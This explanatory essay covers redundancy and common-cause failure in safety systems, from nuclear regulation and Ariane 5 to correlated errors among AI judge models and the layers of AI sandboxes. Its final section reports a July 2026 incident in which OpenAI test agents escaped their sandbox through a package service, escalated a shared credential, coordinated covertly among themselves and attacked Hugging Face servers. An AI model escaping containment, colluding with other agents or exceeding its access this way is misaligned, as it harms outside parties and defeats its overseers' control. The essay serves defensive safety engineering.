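Nuclear regulators require redundancy by law. Under the single-failure criterion, a safety system must still do its job after any one failure (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015, *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a report for the Canadian regulator). The International Atomic Energy Agency also counts spurious action as a failure, so an analyst must consider what happens if a valve opens when it shouldn't, as well as if it sticks.

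US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require that no single failure cause a reactor to lose its protection function. Several failures caused by one occurrence count as a single failure. Taking a channel out of service also must not reduce redundancy below the required minimum, unless the operator can show by other means that the system is reliable enough.

To apply the test to an AI agent, a reviewer assumes that the gate approves everything and checks whether anything else would stop the deletion. The design fails if the agent's credential covers deletions and its sandbox has a path to the live database. The reviewer then restores the gate and assumes that something else has failed, with candidates including the voter, the alert channel and the person on call. The test doesn't require a failure rate, so it is useful for AI safeguards that have no long record of failures.

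*Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says that searching for the worst single failure has produced generally robust designs. But the committee concluded from operating experience and risk analyses that the single failure criterion had not always assured adequate reliability. Redundancy alone may not protect against failures with a common cause, several independent failures at once, the loss of support systems, damage to equipment in one place, or repeated human error.

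The treatment of common causes is unsettled. A fire that destroys two channels seems to count as a single failure under the US definition, because it is one occurrence. Yet the introduction to the same criteria, which dates from 1971, lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters for which specific requirements are still unfinished. ANS's *Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems* (2002), an industry standard, excludes common-mode failures.

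The criterion also doesn't account for probability. A designer must provide for a single fault even if it is very unlikely, but may ignore two likely faults that happen together. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, removing redundancy changed the estimated frequency of core damage greatly for some systems and barely for others, and the size of the effect varied a hundredfold. By then, the regulator had added separate requirements for particular dangers, such as the loss of all AC power at a plant.

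Another US rule, in the eCFR, gives nuclear plant operators 60 days to report any event in which a single cause disabled two independent channels of a system needed for functions such as shutting down the reactor. Operators must report the event even if the plant did not need the system at the time. AI developers could usefully keep similar records, because counting only harmful incidents would miss most of the occasions when two safeguards were down at the same time.

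### The beta factor

The simplest way to put common causes into the formulas is to divide each channel's failure rate in two. A fraction β (beta) of its failures strike all the channels at once, and the rest strike that channel alone. For a 1-out-of-2 pair, the average probability of failure on demand becomes

((1 − β)LT)²/3 + βLT/2.

The second term is the formula for a single channel with a failure rate of βL. Lundteigen and Rausand draw it in their block diagrams as one virtual component in series with the redundant channels. Every redundant pair with a shared cause of failure therefore contains a single point of failure, even though no physical part corresponds to it.

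With L = 0.02 a year, T = 1 year and β = 10 per cent, the results are

one channel: 0.02 ÷ 2 = 0.01

two independent channels: 0.02² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00013

two channels with shared causes: 0.018² ÷ 3 + 0.002 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011.

Adding a second channel makes the safeguard 75 times less likely to fail if the two channels share no causes of failure. If even one failure in ten affects both channels, the safeguard is only nine times less likely to fail than with a single channel.

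Adding a third identical channel, with any one of the three able to trip the system, would lower the probability of failure only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. In this model, adding channels can never reduce the single-channel probability by more than a factor of 1/β, which is ten here. Reducing β to 2 per cent would help far more, lowering the probability for two channels to about 0.0003.

More frequent testing helps less when the channels can fail together. If they failed independently, testing monthly instead of yearly would cut the pair's probability of failure by a factor of 144, because the formula squares the test interval T. With β at 10 per cent, the factor is only about 13.

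Shared causes also narrow the difference in missed demands between voting arrangements. Independent 2-out-of-3 channels miss three times as many demands as a 1-out-of-2 pair. With β at 10 per cent, they miss only about 1.2 times as many, so they protect against false trips with little increase in missed demands. In Lundteigen and Rausand's 2-out-of-3 example, shared causes account for about 87 per cent of the probability of failure.

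The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every channel or only one. A cause could instead disable two of three channels, which would defeat a 2-out-of-3 group but not a system in which any one channel can act alone. The PDS method, which Lundteigen (2007) presents, adds a correction factor for voting arrangements other than 1-out-of-2.

Choosing β is a bigger difficulty. Engineers often score a design against a checklist that covers things such as separation and training, and values of a few per cent are common for sensors. A checklist developed for pressure sensors is weak evidence about two AI models that review commands. Two copies of the same program share their design faults, so a small β would be plainly wrong for those faults.

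### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after main-engine ignition began. Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software measured its position and movement. One was active, and the main computer would switch immediately to the other, which was already running, if the active unit failed.

Both of the rocket's inertial reference units failed within about a twentieth of a second of each other, the backup first, according to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996). Their software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value that format can hold. The resulting error made each unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer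 treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Its engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, and because they believed these either could not grow too large or had a wide safety margin. For this variable, that was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

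The calculation aligned the unit before launch and was not needed in flight. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because on earlier Ariane rockets this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped late, a feature Ariane 5 did not need.

Lions traces the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. The rule was reasonable for those, because a unit with a faulty chip should stop and let the healthy one take over. But in this case both units were healthy, and the software they shared shut them down. A third identical unit would have shut down too. Shutting down was also not fail-safe, because a rocket in flight needs guidance.

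A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, but the specification for the units left out the new trajectory, and the full-flight simulations used software models in place of the real units. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping, and that the project reconsider which components were critical, counting software faults as possible single-point failures.

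### Defences against shared causes

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause of such a failure, which makes a channel fail, from the coupling factor, which makes several channels fail together. On Ariane 5 the root cause was the unprotected conversion, and the coupling factor was the identical software. Nobody can list every root cause in advance, so looking for what the channels share is often more practical.

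Physical separation protects against fires, floods and overheating. The US reactor criteria in the eCFR also require separation between protection and control, so that a fault in the system that runs the reactor still leaves an adequate protection system. For an AI agent, the gate should likewise run on a different machine and under a different account from the agent. If the agent can edit the gate's rules, a mistake that the gate should catch can also disable the gate.

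Using different suppliers and designs protects against a defect in one product. The same criteria require two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles, only one of which has to use control rods. Pairing a gate that uses a fixed list with one that uses an AI model follows the same principle. However, separately written programs and different AI models can still make the same mistakes.

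Adding a different channel can be better than duplicating the first, even if the different one fails more often. If two channels have failure rates L₁ and L₂ and share no causes of failure, Lundteigen and Rausand give a 1-out-of-2 failure probability of L₁L₂T²/3. Suppose the first channel fails 0.02 times a year and the second 0.1 times. The pair's failure probability is about 0.0007, compared with 0.0011 for two identical channels that each fail 0.02 times a year, with β at 10 per cent. Assuming complete independence is optimistic, but the mixed pair remains better as long as shared causes add less than about 0.0004. The drawback is that staff have to understand and maintain two products.

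Staggered testing means testing the channels at different times. Staff who test two channels on the same morning can make the same calibration error on both. If both are tested on the same day each year, a shared failure also goes unnoticed for six months on average. Scheduling the yearly tests six months apart, and checking the other channel whenever one fails its test, reduces this to three months. In the worked example, this lowers the probability from 0.0011 to about 0.0006, even if β stays the same. NTNU's exercise assumes that staggering also cuts β from 5 to 2 per cent.

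Separate power supplies matter most for safeguards that need electricity to act. If both channels depend on one supply, and it is unavailable on one demand in 2,000, the supply alone adds 0.0005 to the probability of failure. When a gate fails closed, a power cut causes a false trip instead. The rules in the eCFR require US reactors to have two physically independent circuits from the grid but allow those circuits to share a switchyard. Regulators evidently judged complete separation not worth requiring, and compensated by also requiring on-site power.

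For software safeguards, credentials deserve at least as much attention as power supplies. Even if two gates come from different suppliers and run in different buildings, one administrator account may be able to switch both off. Each gate needs its own administrator and credentials. The company should also check how staff recover lost passwords, because if both accounts reset through the same mailbox, anyone with access to it could take over both.

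## Whether diverse software and AI checks fail independently

Two checks can run on separate machines, come from separate suppliers and use separate passwords, yet still let the same unsafe command through because it is hard for either to assess. If this happens often, multiplying their individual failure probabilities greatly underestimates the chance that both will fail.

Software engineers first faced this problem in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on the answer, like the modules in triple modular redundancy. The aim is to avoid the design faults that identical copies share. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Swedish State Railways ran two programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Engineers usually calculated the benefit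 by assuming that separately written programs would fail independently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the acceptance test would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

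Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, including two in which eight failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than that average. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 of the million cases, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have been expected to fail together less than once. Instead, the Irvine program failed on all 323 cases that the Virginia program failed on. A system that needed only one of them to be right would have failed as often as the Virginia program alone.

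The shared faults were ordinary mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer's precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused any of them.

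The experiment was limited because the programmers were students, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and there was only one problem to solve. However, the programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the shared mistakes. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the technique might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it was useless.

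When two programs fail together, the failure can still be detected if their wrong answers differ. A rule like the Swedish railway's would then turn the signal red. Comparing answers helps less with action gates, because if the only answers are "allow" and "block", two gates that are both wrong about a dangerous command will always agree.

### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if the teams writing them had no contact. They considered all the programs that competent teams might write for a specification. For each input, θ (theta) is the proportion of those programs that fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is.

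Now choose two of the programs at random. On an input of difficulty θ, each fails with probability θ, so both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

probability that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The independence calculation omits the variance in difficulty across inputs. This variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so in practice an average pair of programs fails together more often than independence predicts.

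Suppose θ is 0.01 for 90 per cent of inputs and 0.5 for the other 10 per cent. Then

mean of θ: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

both fail, assuming independence: 0.059² ≈ 0.0035

both actually fail: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025.

The two programs fail together about seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If the first program has failed, the input is probably one of the hard ones, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 6 per cent to about 43 per cent. Adding a third program would only halve the joint failure probability, to about 1.25 per cent, because nearly all the remaining failures are on hard inputs. If failures were independent, the third program would reduce it 17-fold.

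Both channels are in working order here, and a test with easy inputs would reveal no fault in either. The beta factor is usually explained with a different case, in which some event disables both channels.

Voting can reduce reliability on the hardest inputs. If most programs fail on an input, adding voters raises the chance of a wrong majority, as it does with modules that are more likely to fail than to work.

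Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all possible pairs. A particular pair may have its faults in different places and never fail together, so choosing the pair carefully can help.

### Programs that find different things hard

One way to look for such pairs is to make the teams use different methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, θ₁ for the first and θ₂ for the second, and

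probability that both fail = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

To see how, suppose each method again fails half the time on 10 per cent of inputs and 1 per cent of the time on the rest, but the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap. Each program still fails on 5.9 per cent of inputs overall. The probability that both fail is

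0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0011,

which is less than a third of the independent figure and about a twentieth of the figure for two programs with the same hard inputs.

It is hard to know in advance which methods will differ in this way. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. Using different programming languages is therefore probably not enough if both teams solve the problem in the same way.

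Testing can show whether two software channels fail independently only if their failures are common enough to observe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable. If two channels are required to fail together no more than once in a billion demands, nobody can run enough tests to check that they meet the requirement.

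### AI programmers repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five AI coding agents, which used 23 models between them to write 48 programs from the original missile specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that many of the programs failed together, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

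Ghanem also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who gave 224 programming problems to 12 models. A majority vote among five programs from different models achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Neither study has been peer-reviewed. They suggest that combining models is worthwhile, but that safety calculations should not include the full benefit of independence.

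### One set of rules and four AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested how often rule-based gates and language-model judges miss the same actions, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a gate should block. The rule layer had 174 rules, each matching a pattern in the action's text. The four judges were GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each check could answer allow, warn, block or review (ask a human). The figures below count an answer of allow or warn to a dangerous action as a miss.

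The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, they would have missed about 1.1 per cent of the actions in common. They actually missed 5.2 per cent, or 29 actions, in common. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

The rule layer was less accurate, missing 13.4 per cent, but it complemented Opus much better. If their failures were independent, the rule layer and Opus would both miss the same 1.4 per cent of actions, and they both missed 1.3 per cent, or seven actions. When Opus missed an action, the rule layer also missed it 12 per cent of the time, close to its usual rate.

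Yang converts such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. Let g be the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two checks is the square root of their product. If P is the observed joint miss rate, the number of equivalent layers n satisfies gⁿ = P, so

n = ln P ÷ ln g.

For the two pairs,

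Haiku and Opus: g = 0.105, so n = ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

rules and Opus: g = √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, so n = ln 0.0125 ÷ ln 0.119 ≈ 2.1.

The second judge therefore adds about a third of an independent layer, while the rules add a whole one. The value of 2.1 doesn't show that the rules and Opus miss the same cases less often than independent checks would, because it is based on only seven cases that both missed, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.5.

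The measure can overstate independence when one check is much better than the other. If one misses 1 per cent of actions and the other misses 50 per cent, n is about 1.7 even if the second check catches nothing that the first misses. Yang therefore reports the lowest value each pair could have. It is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus, so unequal accuracy does not explain the gap between the two pairs.

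A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to other checks. Yang gave the rule layer an extra pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the layer's misses by up to a quarter, depending on how he counted reviews. But every group of three judges already caught the additional actions that the pack caught, so adding the pack to those groups' rule layer prevented no further harm.

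### Why a different vendor may not help

Yang tested whether judges from different vendors are more independent by adding one from DeepSeek, which he ran on two of his three collections of actions. Paired with each of the other four judges, it gave between 1.3 and 1.4 equivalent layers, about the same as two Claude models. Paired with the rule layer, it gave 1.8.

According to Yang, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when models from different vendors are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer in most cases. If two models chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree only a third of the time.

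In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues measured how often models share mistakes, adjusting for agreement by chance. As Ghanem reports, they found that errors became more correlated as models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favoured models similar to itself. If that trend continues, replacing both judges with better models could reduce how often each one misses a problem while making the second less useful as a backup.

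Ghanem gives a plausible explanation for why models from different vendors make the same mistakes. Vendors train on overlapping collections of public text and code, sometimes build on the same earlier models, and use many of the same tests to define good performance. Buying from a second vendor changes some of the training but may leave the sources of the shared mistakes in place.

Neither Yang's data nor these studies show how much each source contributes. Some actions may be hard for any judge. Difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses, and he concluded that the data could not determine the exact share.

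### Limits of Yang's measurements

No attacker tried to get past the checks in Yang's tests. Someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them and word it to mislead the judge. The near-independence of the rules and the judge was therefore shown only for the actions tested, and it gives no assurance against someone looking for an action that both will miss.

The rule layer, which comes from Yang's safety system AgentTrust, also had an advantage on most of the data. Its developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections and added rules after finding misses in another. On the third, which covers cloud services and other areas the rules were not written for, the rule layer missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions. Even a fully independent check with that miss rate would let through about half of the dangerous actions that the other check missed.

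Yang also tested the checks on a collection of risky commands from another research team. Every check missed most of them. The pairs with the rule layer were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, and the judge pairs were still closer to complete overlap. The ranking of the pairs therefore seems more dependable than the exact values. Yang planned a formal test of whether the rules and the judges were independent, but the results did not establish independence.

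Changing how requests for human review were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4 per cent of the 560 if a human always catches the actions sent for review, but 9.8 per cent if nobody responds and those actions go ahead. The table shows how many of the 560 actions got past every check in a group.

| Checks used together | Missed by all, if a human catches every review | Missed by all, if reviews stop nothing |
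|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 35 |
| All four judges | 5 | 19 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 14 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2 |

If reviews stop nothing, the rules with any single judge do better than all four judges together. If a human catches every review, the four judges do better than the rules with Haiku or with Opus. For a company with reviewers only during the day, the better setup could differ between day and night.

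The judge also changed during the study. Yang sent the actions to Opus in 112 batches and requested Opus 5 each time, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field in the record naming the model that had replied. The switch affected 79 per cent of the dangerous actions in the cloud collection and 32 per cent of those in the collection used to tune the rules.

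Both of the main pairs above include Opus, so their miss rates mix two versions of it. Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of all three Claude models. Individual miss rates changed, with Opus missing 72 actions instead of 59, but the difference between the two kinds of pair remained. With reviews counted as misses, the judge pairs were still worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers and the pairs with the rules 1.9 to 2.2. A company that measures a judge once and doesn't check later which version is running may be relying on figures for a different model.

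### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

The same question applies to methods for training models to behave safely. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai compare seven of these methods against seven conditions in which they might fail, including a sudden jump in AI capability, a model that only pretends to be aligned during training, and secret cooperation between AI systems.

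Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: rewarding a model according to human ratings, rewarding it according to an AI's ratings, and training a strong model on answers from a weaker one. According to the comparison, the second and third are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and the first is vulnerable to five of them. Using all three would therefore add much less protection than using three techniques that fail independently.

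Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that each technique is resistant to conditions that could defeat the other, and that only one of the seven conditions could defeat both. In that condition, a model behaves well on cases like those in training but generalises from them dangerously.

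Dung and Mai's comparison is a conceptual analysis without measurements, which they describe as exploratory. They consider whether a technique could fail under a condition, but don't estimate how often, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may still fail on different occasions. The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a human breaks a task into parts for weaker AI systems. The summary table lists the technique as safe from deception and secret cooperation, while the text treats both as possible. The comparison is useful for choosing which combinations of techniques to test, but it doesn't support calculating a failure probability.

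### A channel simple enough to be perfect

All these results make it risky to multiply two failure probabilities. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case where a different multiplication is justified. The case pairs a complex channel with one so simple that it may have no faults that matter for safety.

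Let a be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand. Let b be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

probability that both fail ≤ probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect = a × b.

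The multiplication holds because the simple channel was either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrived. A hard demand makes the complex channel more likely to fail but doesn't change whether the simple channel contains a fault. The probability that the simple channel fails on a given demand, however, may well depend on how hard that demand is, so multiplying the two channels' failure rates doesn't work. The result is also conservative, because it counts an imperfect simple channel as failing every time the complex one does.

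The gate in the running example misses one wrong deletion in 100. Suppose the database's permissions are a second, simple channel, and engineers judge the chance that they contain a fault that would allow a deletion to be 1 in 50. The probability that a wrong deletion gets past both is then at most 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. With 20 wrong deletions proposed each year, the expected number of harmful deletions is at most 0.004 a year.

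This is an average over many companies in the same position. In 49 out of 50, the permissions are perfect and no wrong deletion gets through. In the other one, the permissions may provide no protection, and the gate alone would miss one wrong deletion every five years. The company doesn't know whether its own permissions are perfect, so b measures its engineers' confidence in the permissions, not how often the permissions fail.

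Claiming a low value of b requires good evidence. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small program meets its specification, or test every setting of a simple permission. A run of tests without a failure is only limited evidence. Even a proof depends on its assumptions. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that it matches its specification. The proof assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly, and it cannot show that the specification describes the right behavior.

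A mistaken specification can also make both channels fail. If the engineers overlook one way of deleting the database, both the gate and the permissions may miss it. As with the credential that got past all ten layers, even a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a mistake would exceed the 0.0002 calculated above.

Yang's rule layer does not qualify as possibly perfect, because it missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its errors were nearly independent of the judges' errors on most of his data, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. A language model that judges commands doesn't qualify either.

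A possibly perfect channel is particularly valuable against attackers. If an attacker finds a command that the complex channel always misses, a rises to 1 and the bound becomes b, or 1 in 50 in the example, because perfect permissions still refuse every deletion. This average is less reassuring if attackers can find out which companies have faulty permissions and target them.

### Combining permissions, rules and judges

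These results suggest using permissions first for harms that someone can define exactly. If the agent never needs to delete the live database, it should have no credential that allows this. The engineers have to check that the agent cannot delete the database with any credential it can reach, including a stray one like the token at PocketOS.

Permissions can't help when the agent legitimately needs the same power that would cause the harm. An agent that removes expired accounts must be able to delete accounts, including the wrong ones. Rules can block recognisable mistakes, such as a command with no limit on how many accounts it deletes. A model-based judge can then check the context, such as whether the accounts in the command match those in the user's request. Ghanem similarly argues that fixed checks in general are limited by how much they cover, not by a lack of independence from a language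 model.

Adding a good set of rules usually helps more than adding a second judge. If Yang's miss rates applied to the 20 wrong deletions a year, Haiku and Opus together would let through about one a year, and the rules with Opus about one every four years. If permissions also made 18 of the 20 impossible, the rules and Opus would let through about one every 40 years. The real figures could be far worse, because a company's rules may fit its own agents no better than Yang's rules fitted the cloud services. Where the rules miss half of the dangerous actions, writing better rules may help most, provided they catch actions that the judge misses.

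Testing whether the checks fail independently means running every check on the same set of dangerous actions and counting how many get past all of them. The set should include actions that nobody used when writing the rules. A request for review should count as a catch only if a person will answer it before the action runs, and the record should show which version of each model replied. The set also has to be large. With only 50 dangerous actions, two judges like Haiku and Opus would be expected to share two or three misses, and the rules and Opus would be expected to share one or none. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

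## How containment for AI agents is built, and how it failed at OpenAI in July 2026

Containment limits what every command can reach, so unlike a gate or a judge, it doesn't depend on detecting the dangerous ones. That makes it the main protection when developers test an agent whose behaviour they can't yet predict, or when they switch off its other safeguards to see what it can do. But a sandbox usually consists of several barriers, and these can share weaknesses, just as two judges can.

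### The layers of a sandbox

The innermost barrier surrounds the process, the running program that carries out the agent's commands. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps one process from reading another's memory. A container extends this separation to files and network connections, so the agent seems to have a computer to itself. Containers use few computing resources because all those on one machine share a kernel, but this also means that an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to reach every container on the machine.

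A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, which runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine, unless it also exploits a flaw in the hypervisor. If 50 containers share one virtual machine, an agent that takes over the machine controls the other 49 containers and can use its network connection. A micro virtual machine can start in a fraction of a second because it simulates very few devices, so every run can have its own.

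File and credential limits restrict what an agent can do with what is inside the sandbox. Staff can make system files read-only, keep customer data out, and issue a credential that works for only one service and expires when the task ends. The kernel enforces the file limits, so an agent that controls the kernel can ignore them. The credential's limits are enforced by the service that checks it. If many sandboxes hold the same credential, a flaw that adds to its powers affects every agent using it, and staff can't tell from the service's records which agent used it.

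Network rules control where traffic from the sandbox can go. A firewall that denies by default drops every connection that isn't on its list of allowed connections. It has to run outside the virtual machine, because an agent with full control of a machine can rewrite any rules that the machine applies to itself. But one administrator account often manages both the firewall and the virtual machines. Anyone who obtains that account's credentials can open a new route without attacking the firewall.

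The firewall's list contains the permitted services, which may include a log collector, a stored copy of the web, and a package service that supplies software libraries. These services run outside the sandbox, usually with more access than the agent has, and the agent can send them any input.

Monitoring doesn't block anything by itself. It needs records that the agent can't alter, and the monitor's credentials should stay out of the agent's reach even if the agent breaks through the other layers. The people on call are the last layer. They know mostly what the monitor reports, so they tend to miss what it misses. They can stop a run only if they have the authority to do so and a command that reaches every copy of the agent.

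### How a permitted service lends out its reach

Suppose the agent in the running example needs a library. The firewall blocks the public site that distributes it, so the company runs a package service on its own network. If the service doesn't have the library, it downloads a copy from the internet and passes it on. An agent inside the sandbox can therefore trigger requests to the internet, as the company intends. Only the service's own code and settings restrict those requests to approved addresses.

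If a flaw in that code lets a user choose the address, the sandbox can reach whatever the service can reach. The firewall will not block this traffic, because the connections from the sandbox to the service and from the service to the internet are both permitted. To find out what a sandbox can reach, engineers have to list the services it can contact, then everything those services can contact, and so on.

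A service that stores what its users write can also connect sandboxes to each other. Suppose 1,200 agents run separately and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The expected number of agents with a way out is 1,200 × 0.0001 = 0.12. If the first to find one can share it with the rest, the chance that any agent finds one is still 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰, or about 11 per cent, but if one does, all 1,200 can use it. The expected number with a way out rises to about 136, more than a thousand times as many.

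A safer design is to fill a package store in advance, disconnect it from the internet, and give each run a fresh read-only copy. Some tasks will then fail because they need a package that nobody foresaw. Those failures are also a risk, since an agent that can't finish a task the intended way may look for another.

### Air gaps, one-way links and software rules

A physical air gap removes the network connection, so a software bug or a stolen administrator password can't open a route through the network. People still have to carry data in and out, however, and malware can travel with it. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, could spread on removable drives to industrial computers with no internet connection. An air gap also prevents live monitoring unless the monitoring system and its staff are inside it.

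A one-way link, or data diode, lets data through in one direction only. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. The receiving side has nothing to transmit with, and if either part breaks, the traffic stops. But the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived. Ordinary web traffic needs replies, so it can't use such a link directly.

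A one-way link into the sandbox could deliver approved packages every night without letting the agent send anything out. Staff would also want to see the logs, which need a second one-way link going out, and an agent can write anything into its own logs. If the machine that receives the logs can influence what goes back in, the two links together form a slow two-way connection.

Software rules are cheaper than physical disconnection, and staff can change them in minutes, but this also means one careless exception can open a route that nobody notices. OpenAI relies on such rules. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the company's training infrastructure is not physically disconnected and keeps the connections it needs to operate. An air gap around a whole training cluster would be hard to work with, but it seems more practical for a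 small cluster reserved for the most dangerous tests.

### The July test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Each agent worked in a container inside a virtual machine, without direct internet access. It could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network. OpenAI's technical report calls this service the agents' "principal egress path" to the internet.

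Between 8 and 13 July, agents got out through the package service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They exploited flaws in the platform's software and used passwords that its users had accidentally made public. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

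OpenAI invited the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack. The access rights that let the agents install packages also let them post messages. As the investigators understood it, nobody had designed the service to keep its users apart, so it could work as specified and still fail to isolate the agents.

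Before July, many runs had also shared one credential for the package service. In May, agents used it to leave notes for each other without exploiting any flaw. In June, agents exploited a flaw in an old part of the service to turn this ordinary credential into an administrator's. Separate credentials would have made it easier to trace activity to particular runs and cut those runs off, though they would not have fixed the flaw.

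### The chances to stop it

Agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. Agents also got out that day through the controlled web access that some runs had. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents around that time.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The technical report doesn't explain why, but perhaps signs of hacking looked normal in a test of hacking. The agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before, and they kept them for another eight days.

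Responders discovered the takeover on 5 July, largely by accident. The agents had sent the service so much traffic that it went down late on 4 July, and the responders restoring it found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version the next day. They also removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the functions they knew were flawed.

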